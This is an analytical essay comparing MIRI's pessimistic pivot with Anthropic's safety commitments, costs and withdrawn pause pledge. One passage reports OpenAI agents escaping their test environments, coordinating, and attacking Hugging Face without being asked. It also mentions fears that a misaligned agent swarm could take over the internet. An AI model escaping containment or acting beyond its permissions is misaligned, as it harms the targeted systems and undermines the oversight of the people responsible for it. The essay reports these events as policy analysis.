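# What It Costs AI Safety Nonprofits and AI Companies to Change Course on Pessimistic Grounds

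## What it means to change course on pessimistic grounds

An organization makes a pessimistic pivot when it changes its main activity because it has concluded that making advanced AI safe is much harder than it had hoped. The term applies mainly to groups founded out of concern about AI. These groups tend to start with a plan for alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If that problem proves too hard or too slow to solve, the plan loses much of its purpose, and the organization's leaders must decide what to do instead.

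The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit funded by donations, changed course on pessimistic grounds in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has said publicly what it would do if safety looked unattainable, but has so far only slowed part of its work. One obvious explanation for the difference is cost, since MIRI had no business to lose and Anthropic has customers, investors and contracts. Another is that the two organizations disagree about how large the danger is and how much good it would do for either of them to change. Choosing between these explanations requires a careful definition of changing course.

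### MIRI's change and Anthropic's conditional promise

For most of its history, MIRI worked on how to build AI systems far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. MIRI (2024) reported that it pulled back from that research in late 2020 and 2021 and moved into communications and governance research in 2023. The old program was shrinking for about two years before MIRI settled on a replacement. By the end of 2024, MIRI believed that alignment research, both its own and others', had progressed far too slowly. It thought an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended work on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

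Pessimism about research was one of two reasons MIRI changed course. Harlan Stewart, of MIRI's communications team, wrote in its April 2024 newsletter that the organization had also become more hopeful, relatively speaking, about governments agreeing to halt frontier development for a very long time. MIRI kept some alignment research going, but its top priority was now public communication and policy.

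A little earlier, in March 2023, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* placed the difficulty of building safe AI on a spectrum from very easy to impossible, which it divided into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" because people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves or dictate its values, so they must not develop or deploy very advanced AI.

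In that last scenario, Anthropic said it would collect as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent serious or catastrophic harm, and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could work to prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it said its role "could" involve channeling "our collective efforts" into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. "Our" might refer to Anthropic's staff or to society at large. The company did not explicitly promise in the passage to stop training or selling its own models.

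The conclusion that "we must not develop or deploy" very advanced systems can be read as a promise to stop, since a company that argued for this and carried on would look absurd. But Anthropic argued in the same document that compelling evidence of danger in large models would probably have to come from work on large models. By that reasoning, a company might warn of the danger and keep building for a while to gather that evidence.

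Anthropic named the failure of safety techniques as a key indicator of a pessimistic scenario but did not say how much failure would put its plan into effect. It also warned that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst cases might look like the optimistic scenario until very powerful systems existed. It said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Later in 2023 it issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards its models need as they become more capable.

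Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to an outright promise in November 2026. In an essay quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise. He also announced in the essay a delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining, the first and most computing-intensive stage of building it.

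Stopping goes further than anything in the 2023 scenario, but Amodei's condition for it is strict. He would stop if he concluded that safe AI is impossible, whereas MIRI changed course on the weaker conclusion that research was moving too slowly to be ready in time. Two organizations could therefore agree exactly on how hard alignment is, and one would change course while the other continued.

### Message, work and product

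People use the word "pivot" for at least three different changes. An organization can change what it tells the public and governments, change what its staff work on, or stop building or selling its product. These changes often happen together, but an organization can make one without the others, and their costs differ greatly.

MIRI changed its message very visibly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its senior researcher, published an opinion piece in *TIME* in early 2023 and then gave a TED talk. In 2025, he and MIRI's president Nate Soares (who posts online as So8res) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. An anniversary essay of the same title (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that a member of Congress held up the book in the chamber.

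MIRI also hired communications staff and started a technical governance team, which designs the technical parts of possible regulation. The team had two members in April 2024, and MIRI wanted five to eight by the end of that year. In its plans for 2026, MIRI (2025) described the governance work as figuring out how to halt the development of superintelligence, from broad plans down to details, and engaging the policymakers who might do it. Changing course meant abandoning research and losing staff, but MIRI had no product to give up because it sold no models and had no paying users.

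A company can change its message without changing anything else, including its release schedule. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI capabilities. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model, according to Wang and Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). This is poor evidence of insincerity, because the model was almost certainly near completion when the essay appeared.

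The cost of reassigning staff is harder to estimate for a company. Wang and Soni noted that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, so the company could double that share and still have most of its research computing left for other purposes. Past some point, though, moving people and computers to safety work means the next model comes late or not at all. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier requires a steady stream of releases.

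In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, the blogger Zvi interpreted its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. On his reading, Anthropic's position is that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, the company's research and its product are nearly the same thing.

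A developer can also end its product partly or completely. It might postpone one model, stop training new models but keep selling existing ones, or withdraw everything. Stopping sales ends its income immediately, while stopping only training means giving up future growth and losing current customers as rivals overtake it.

The statement that MIRI pivoted and Anthropic did not mixes up several comparisons. Both have changed their message, though MIRI wants a halt and Amodei wants a slower pace. Only MIRI has changed its main activity. Anthropic also has to decide what to do about its product, a decision MIRI doesn't face. Anyone who claims that pivoting is cheap for nonprofits and ruinous for companies has to specify which change they mean, because the cost to MIRI of taking on new work and the cost to a company of closing its business are costs of different changes.

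### When a change is worth its cost

A simple test helps to keep the competing explanations apart. A change is worth making when

risk × share of the risk removed × value of avoiding the catastrophe > cost of the change.

The risk is the organization's estimate of the probability of catastrophe if it doesn't change course. The share is the fraction of that risk that its change would remove, after accounting for how others respond. Suppose an organization puts the risk at 20% and expects its change to remove one hundredth of it. The risk then falls by 0.2 percentage points, to 19.8%, so the change is worth making if avoiding the catastrophe is worth more than 500 times what the change costs. That threshold is $5 billion for a change that costs $10 million, and $50 trillion for one that costs $100 billion.

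Whether an organization changes course on pessimistic grounds may depend mainly on how high it believes the risk is, whether it expects its own change to remove a meaningful share of that risk, or how much it would lose by changing. If potential loss matters most, an organization with a great deal to lose will stay put even when it is frightened. MIRI and Anthropic differ on all three factors, so comparing them cannot show which one matters most without evidence from other cases.

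The probability of catastrophe has less room to vary than the other terms in the test. MIRI regards catastrophe as extremely likely, while Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Wang and Soni. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that the company has not adopted. Moving from 10% to certainty multiplies the left side of the test by only ten, whereas both costs and expected effects can differ by a factor of many thousands between a small charity and a large company.

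The effect of stopping can even be negative. Amodei argued in September that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or places the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers. Anyone who expects a more dangerous developer to fill the gap should refuse to stop even if stopping required no sacrifice. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI, which makes staying in the field and building carefully look valuable. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) disputes how much such choices can reduce the risk without an international agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, one company's restraint removes only a small share of the risk by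 itself, and most of its value would have to come from making an agreement more likely.

An organization's beliefs also affect the other terms of the test, which complicates any conclusion drawn from it. Once MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research would not succeed in time, giving most of it up was, in their view, a much smaller loss than it would have been for someone who still expected it to succeed.

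Whether a change is worthwhile also depends on whose benefits count. Even the $50 trillion in the example is less than a year of the world's economic output, so an organization that gave full weight to everyone's survival would find the expensive change worthwhile if it expected to remove a hundredth of the risk. Cost becomes a serious obstacle when the expected effect is far smaller than that, or when the people who decide give most weight to what they and their backers would lose, rather than to the lower risk for everyone.

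### Who supplies the money and who can claim it

At a nonprofit, those people are mainly donors and staff. MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from a grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two later gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million. Together, these sums roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

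An American charity has no shareholders, and its donors usually cannot demand a completed gift back, so they exert influence by declining to give again. A nonprofit with healthy reserves can therefore change course before learning whether its supporters approve. MIRI did this, and at the end of 2024 it did not yet know how many funders of its alignment research would pay for communications and policy.

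Anthropic gets its money from customers, lenders and investors. Zvi reported from the prospectus that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion in its November stock market debut, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors receive shares in return, and employees hold shares or promises of them. Shareholders have a claim on whatever is left after the company pays everyone else.

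Lenders come before them, and so do the cloud providers with which Anthropic has signed purchase commitments, contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not the company uses it. Revenue depends largely on how much customers use the models, while many infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* listed this mismatch among the main risks in the filing. Slower growth than expected could strain the company's cash and raise the risk of default, and a deliberate halt to sales would do so faster.

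Investors can have a financial claim on a company without controlling it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. That purpose concerns the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is barred from any direct financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold a special share that outvotes everybody else on ordinary matters. Public shareholders have in effect no say in how the company is run, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained.

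On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business pressure, the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's legal form gives its directors some freedom to keep that promise at shareholders' expense, but its public purpose does not release it from its contracts with lenders and cloud providers.

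## The view that cost decides who changes course

Amodei described how strong business pressure was nine months before he promised not to bend to it. "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," he said, in remarks Fortune (2026) published in February. Anthropic was then trying to keep growing its revenue tenfold each year.

According to the cost explanation, this pressure determines whether a company changes course, however frightened its leaders are, and MIRI could act on its pessimism because it had so little to lose. Critics of the industry hold this view most openly, but much of the best evidence for it comes from Amodei's accounts of how his business works.

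### How a company loses the ability to stop

The argument starts from AI companies' need for outside money. Training frontier models costs far more than a young company earns, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, expects that companies at the frontier "are just going to need access to capital" (Buntz, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, 2026). Investors provide that capital because they expect growth. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, based partly on its own forecast that 2028 revenue would be about four times its revenue pace at the time. Anyone who buys shares at that price loses money if the company stays the same size.

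The company then spends the money on fixed obligations. Developers must reserve data centers a year or two ahead, before they know what they will earn. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei imagined buying enough computing power for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and then earning $800 billion. He said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He was explaining why Anthropic buys less than an optimist might, but a deliberate halt would reduce revenue by far more than a fifth. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that Anthropic has since committed about $895 billion to computing power and chips, in deals that it largely cannot back out of. Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment* reported that the investor Michael Burry, a skeptic about AI shares, called the growth needed to pay for these commitments "mandatory".

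Rivals are ready to take the customers of any company that stops. Amodei said in the same interview that a developer cannot just keep selling its current models, because it would fall behind and demand would disappear. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, guessed that the profits would last two months. According to Observer's commentary, several models can do most business tasks equally well, so customers choose the cheapest. Some customers were already moving away from Anthropic while it was still releasing new models. Meta and Microsoft, which spent billions on its technology, have been steering staff toward their own tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, and daily use of OpenAI's competing coding tool rose tenfold in about two months.

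Losing customers also makes it harder for a company to resume development. Amodei told Patel that a developer without revenue could not raise money, sign deals for computing power or buy more of it the next year. A company that halts for two years to let safety research catch up might therefore be unable to return to the frontier.

The last part of the argument concerns who gets to run these companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then backed down after many employees threatened to leave. The forum post *Why can't you just turn it off?* interprets the firing as an attempt to turn off OpenAI's rapid push toward smarter-than-human AI, which failed because people care more about riches than about small changes in the risk of extinction. That account of the motive is a guess, since the board's public complaint was that Altman had not been candid with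 it. Still, the episode showed that a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive and be unable to use it. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* predicts that in a real emergency, too, nobody in control will want to shut the system down, doing so will anger everyone around them, and they will put off the decision for as long as possible.

Selection may start even earlier. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions stories of people who founded frontier companies because they feared what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would do if he built powerful AI first. People who think nobody should build it don't found companies to do so. If this selection is strong, the leaders of frontier companies were unlikely to stop even before they had investors to answer to.

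MIRI, with no shareholders or customers, escaped most of this. Its leaders did not have to fear that a year's hesitation would bankrupt them.

### Why the funders do not stop it either

*Who Can Say No?*, an October governance paper by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), argues that investors are no better placed than AI companies to stop development. A company that pauses alone can lose years of work and its position at the frontier "while the world is no safer". Its investors cannot get back what they have already spent on data centers, and they valued the rest of their investment on the assumption that the company would move fast. The paper concludes that they will not let companies slow down either. It does not attribute this to greed, because everyone involved can act in good faith and still move faster than any of them thinks wise.

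Investors look less helpless later in the paper, where Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the largest asset managers and pension funds own shares in nearly every large company, including the many that are using AI in their own decisions. These funds would suffer if AI failed at scale, and they can ask questions, vote their shares or refuse to invest. They have the means to object, but no single fund has a reason to go first.

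The remedy in the paper fits the cost explanation closely. It asks each company to publish who has the authority to stop a training run or a release, and how long it takes to build a model compared with checking it. The paper asks nobody to slow down, and it recommends this first step partly because a company can take it alone at little disadvantage. Binding stops on training would come later, and only after an agreed number of companies had signed up. (Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.)

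But the paper argues both that pausing alone is expensive and that it makes nobody safer, and only the first claim is about cost.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) puts more weight on money. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine. But he argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals for slowing down all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them once they get in its way.

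Karpf is especially doubtful about Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks inside Anthropic. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators who earn the same will depend on Anthropic's own funders. Karpf concludes that the industry should not be allowed to shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

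Karpf's point about enforcement is strong whatever Amodei's motives are. The listing is weaker evidence about those motives, because someone who thought the world was safer with Anthropic at the frontier would also want the money to keep it there. Altman, by comparison, said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because safety concerns made it a bad moment, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. But OpenAI had already signaled that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, so it gave up little by postponing.

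### A model of three racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan turns the argument about rivals into a mathematical model. Three companies, which he calls labs, go through a "takeoff period" at the same time. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses only what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. More capabilities research shortens the period, with diminishing returns. Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22, partly because computing power doubles every six months.

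A lab that gets there earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main version, a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two level competitors wins 55% of the time instead of a third. All the labs share the danger, because a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the business of all three. Going slower usually reduces that danger, since safety knowledge builds up with time and the labs reach each level of capability knowing more. Each lab tries to maximize

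chance that no catastrophe occurs × discount for arriving late × (value of its business + prize × chance of winning it).

From this formula Gan derives how much good a month's delay must do before a lab will accept it. He measures the good as a cut in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole period. For a single lab, arriving a month later costs 0.25% through the discount and another 2.5% through worse odds of winning, or 2.75% in all. Each lab's systems carry a third of the total danger, so when one lab waits, the total falls by only a third as much as when all three wait. A racing lab therefore slows down only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the hazard by at least

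3 × 2.75% = 8.25%.

Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs, no lab gains or loses ground on the others. A month's delay then has to cut the hazard by only 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower. The table gives the main results from Gan.

| Scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
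| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed the 18 months, taking that figure and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. The 69 months are calculated from what the same labs would do if one rule bound them all and maximized their joint payoff.

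Two forces explain the difference between 18 months and 69. Labs compete for the prize, and each lab ignores the harm its speed does to its rivals' businesses. Removing the competition for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%, because each force magnifies the other. The average of the two is 65%, which drops to 44% when Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%.

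The results also depend heavily on how decisive an early lead is. Racing labs spend 8% on research and take 29 months if a lead matters half as much, but spend as much as they can and finish in under 15 months if it matters twice as much. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for others are enough to explain the race in the model, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous.

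Gan's model includes only part of the cost explanation. It leaves customer revenue out of what labs try to maximize and has no lenders or contracts. A lab that slows down loses commercially only because its payoff comes later and its chance at the prize shrinks. Real companies would also lose income and still owe their suppliers, so the model probably understates what stopping would cost them.

Its results for a single cautious lab fit poorly with the cost explanation, though. If one lab cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan stresses that this is only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve, but 18 percentage points is a large reduction for one company to bring about. Under the payoff formula, the cautious lab ends up about a fifth worse off because it has almost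 no chance of winning the prize, but this calculation counts only its own business. If the lab valued everyone else's survival at least as much as the part of its business that doesn't depend on the prize, it would do better by slowing down. In this model, then, cost deters a lab from cutting back only if the lab gives little weight to the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

### What the explanation predicts

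The cost explanation is useful only if some evidence could count against it. It makes at least three predictions about who changes course and when.

If cost decides who changes course, companies will take cheap steps first: they will publish policies and admit evaluators long before they delay a model, and delay models long before they give up training or sales. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary. This fits the view, but almost any theory predicts that people try cheap precautions first. The view also predicts, more distinctively, that companies will not take the expensive steps when their leaders become much more alarmed, unless stopping has also become cheaper. A company that halted training out of fear, with its contracts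 and investors still in place, would be strong evidence against the view.

If this view is right, companies would also weaken their promises as the money at stake grows. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause fits this prediction, but it is equally consistent with the company having changed its mind about what pausing alone could achieve. A company that made its promises stricter as its obligations grew, and then kept them at real expense, would be evidence against the view.

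Finally, the view predicts that among equally worried organizations, those with less to lose will change course sooner. This is its most informative prediction and the hardest to check, because organizations rarely have matching beliefs, and MIRI and Anthropic do not. Comparing Anthropic with Google might be fairer, because Google has other large businesses and could more easily survive without frontier models. If Google's leaders were as worried as Anthropic's, the view implies that Google would slow down first.

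### The locked room

John Locke described a man who wakes up in a locked room and stays happily because he enjoys the company. The lock would stop him from leaving, but it isn't why he stays. The whole argument that cost decides who changes course has the same problem. Huge contracts and impatient shareholders show that stopping would be hard for Anthropic, but not that its leaders have wanted to stop and found that they couldn't. Amodei says he still believes that safe AI is possible, and if he means it, Anthropic's leaders have not yet tried to stop.

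People inside the industry also seem to have several motives at once. In testimony to Canada's parliament (recorded on openparliament.ca), the AI researcher David Krueger listed both the desire to make a great deal of money and the thought that "If we don't do it, somebody else will." Someone with both motives would carry on even if one of them disappeared.

Anthropic's finances are also not quite as tight as Amodei's bankruptcy example suggests. He told Patel that things would have to go "pretty badly" before the company was in financial trouble. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports that in November he told prospective shareholders that healthy margins and cash reserves make the bet on computing power less risky. A company with such margins and reserves can probably afford some delay, even if it could not survive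 an indefinite halt.

A company's beliefs can also create the cost of changing course. A company that expected to stop within a few years would be unlikely to sign contracts that run to 2045. Anthropic's leaders took on those obligations because they had already decided to keep building, and the obligations now make that decision harder to reverse. They had no such contracts in 2021, when they founded the company and chose to build.

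## The view that belief and expected effect decide

Anthropic's founders chose to build frontier models before they had any contracts requiring it. They may have believed that a careful developer does more good by competing than by staying out, or that careful work could make AI safe. Either belief could also explain why the company still builds frontier models.

Belief and expected effect are different explanations, though people often confuse them. If expected effect decides, a company may keep building while expecting disaster because it thinks leaving would make disaster more likely. If belief decides, Anthropic continues because it has not concluded, as MIRI has, that alignment is failing. Under either explanation, the company's finances would not affect its decision.

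### What happens after a company stops

When MIRI gave up most of its alignment research, it had no customers to lose to a rival, and its decision didn't make any other organization more dangerous by bringing it closer to building smarter-than-human AI. If MIRI's leaders misjudged the research, the world lost some findings it might have used.

When a frontier company stops, it strengthens its rivals, because its customers and many of its engineers move to them. If those rivals take fewer precautions, the world may end up in more danger than before, and stopping would be a mistake even if the company lost nothing by it.

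Jacob Coxon, a former pretraining researcher at Anthropic, says people there think along these lines. He resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that his Anthropic colleagues understood the stakes well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk." Coxon rejects this reasoning, so he is a fairly good witness that people at the company hold it.

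Amodei gives a more hopeful version, which he calls a "Race to the Top." He says Anthropic can move the industry toward safer practices by showing that they work and by using them to win staff and customers. He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This works best for the leading company, and he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. A company that had stopped would have much less of this influence, since few recruits or customers would choose it over its rivals.

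Anthropic also argued in 2023 that it needed large models for its safety research. It expected many of the most serious problems to appear only in systems near human level, and said that some safety methods could not be tried on small models. On that view, a company that leaves the frontier can no longer study the danger that made it leave. But this argument has become weaker as models have improved. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. A company that stopped training new models could keep studying the ones it already had for a year or two, provided it could still pay for the computers.

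A bigger difficulty is that every developer can make the same case. Each can regard itself as the careful one and the others as the threat, and the argument then justifies all of them in continuing. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon warned that people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Zvi lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected to an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Taken literally, that comment rules out any slowdown that would lose the company its lead, however dangerous the technology becomes. It therefore matters a great deal whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and by how much.

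### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote this reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a binary trigger under which Anthropic would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

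Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from the more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic says it will work toward the industry measures by example and by lobbying, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do together. It argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without them, the result could be "a world that is less safe." It said that whoever had the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, while more careful companies would no longer be able to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors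 are blazing ahead."

The claim about who would set the pace needs more support than Anthropic gave it. Weaker safeguards don't by themselves make a developer faster, and the other companies might have less reason to hurry if the leader left. The harm from leaving is clearest if the rivals are both close behind and much less careful.

Anthropic's policy still includes some promises to delay. An appendix sets out three situations in which the company's conduct depends on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

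| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
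| A competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

One would expect the promise to use up a lead from a company that cares about effect. While no rival is close, the company can wait without letting a more reckless one take the lead, so the objection to pausing unilaterally no longer applies. Waiting would still be expensive, because the company could charge a great deal for the only model of its kind. If Anthropic ever gave up such a lead for safety's sake, the cost explanation would look much weaker.

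Anthropic has given up little so far to keep the promise, which may never apply. The leading developers release models of similar strength within weeks of one another, so clear evidence that nobody else is close will be hard to find. Anthropic warned that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in. But the question of whether the promise applies could come up soon. The company kept the appendix in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April. Zvi reported in *AI #193* that by November the company was warning in its share prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

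In a post explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons for the change, not all of which concern rivals. It had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would produce evidence that persuaded governments and other companies to act, but in practice the thresholds were blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

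The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards that future models would need looked impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND on protecting models from theft. RAND judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, could not currently be met and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had committed to meeting such a standard would have to stop even if it thought stopping was useless.

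In the same post, Anthropic said it had been able to introduce its current safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company," and that this might not hold for stricter ones. The company would not have needed to say this if it were arguing only from the safeguards' expected effect. The statement shows that it was considering the expense of its precautions as well as their usefulness, though not that money was its real motive.

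The loss of a fixed limit troubled outsiders more than the reasoning did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on its own judgment of which arguments were reasonable. He still preferred that it drop the commitments openly rather than break them quietly later. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also described honesty as better than keeping promises the company wouldn't follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

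That worry has some basis. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, and Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes. If other companies copy Anthropic's promises, they may also copy its decision to withdraw one. An estimate of what a lone pledge achieves should include that influence, but Anthropic's argument for dropping the pledge mostly leaves it out.

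### One step alone, two with others

In January 2026, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei considered slowing AI development fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down.

Amodei said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was that in July, OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, without anyone asking them to. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), investigators found that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments over several months, shared information and divided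 up roles. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

He also thought a slowdown had become more useful. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he wrote, there was little to do with the extra time, because that year's models could hardly deceive anyone or act in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Now, he thought, another year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

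The essay's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. It promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its training processes as well as its finished models and report incidents. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some useful agreements of this kind would be legally difficult and need government support. In the third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

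The first step is meant to let others check that a company is keeping its promises, which makes later agreements easier to trust, but it does not slow the company down. The parts of the plan that would slow AI development depend on competitors or on governments, including China's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily while legislation was under way, and insisted that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

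If the effect explanation is right, we would expect this division of labor, in which a company acts alone where that works and with others where it does not. A company that wanted to limit its losses would also make this choice, because admitting evaluators would hurt its business far less than losing ground to OpenAI. Amodei's wording supports both readings. He recommended coordinated pacing partly because it would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

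The timing fits the cost explanation less well. Anthropic had far more money at stake in the fall than in January, with its share sale approaching and its computing commitments growing, yet Amodei had become more willing to slow down. He had also come to see the danger as greater and extra time as more useful for addressing it. This is weak evidence that belief and expected effect decide, because the steps were modest, as Puel noted in September.

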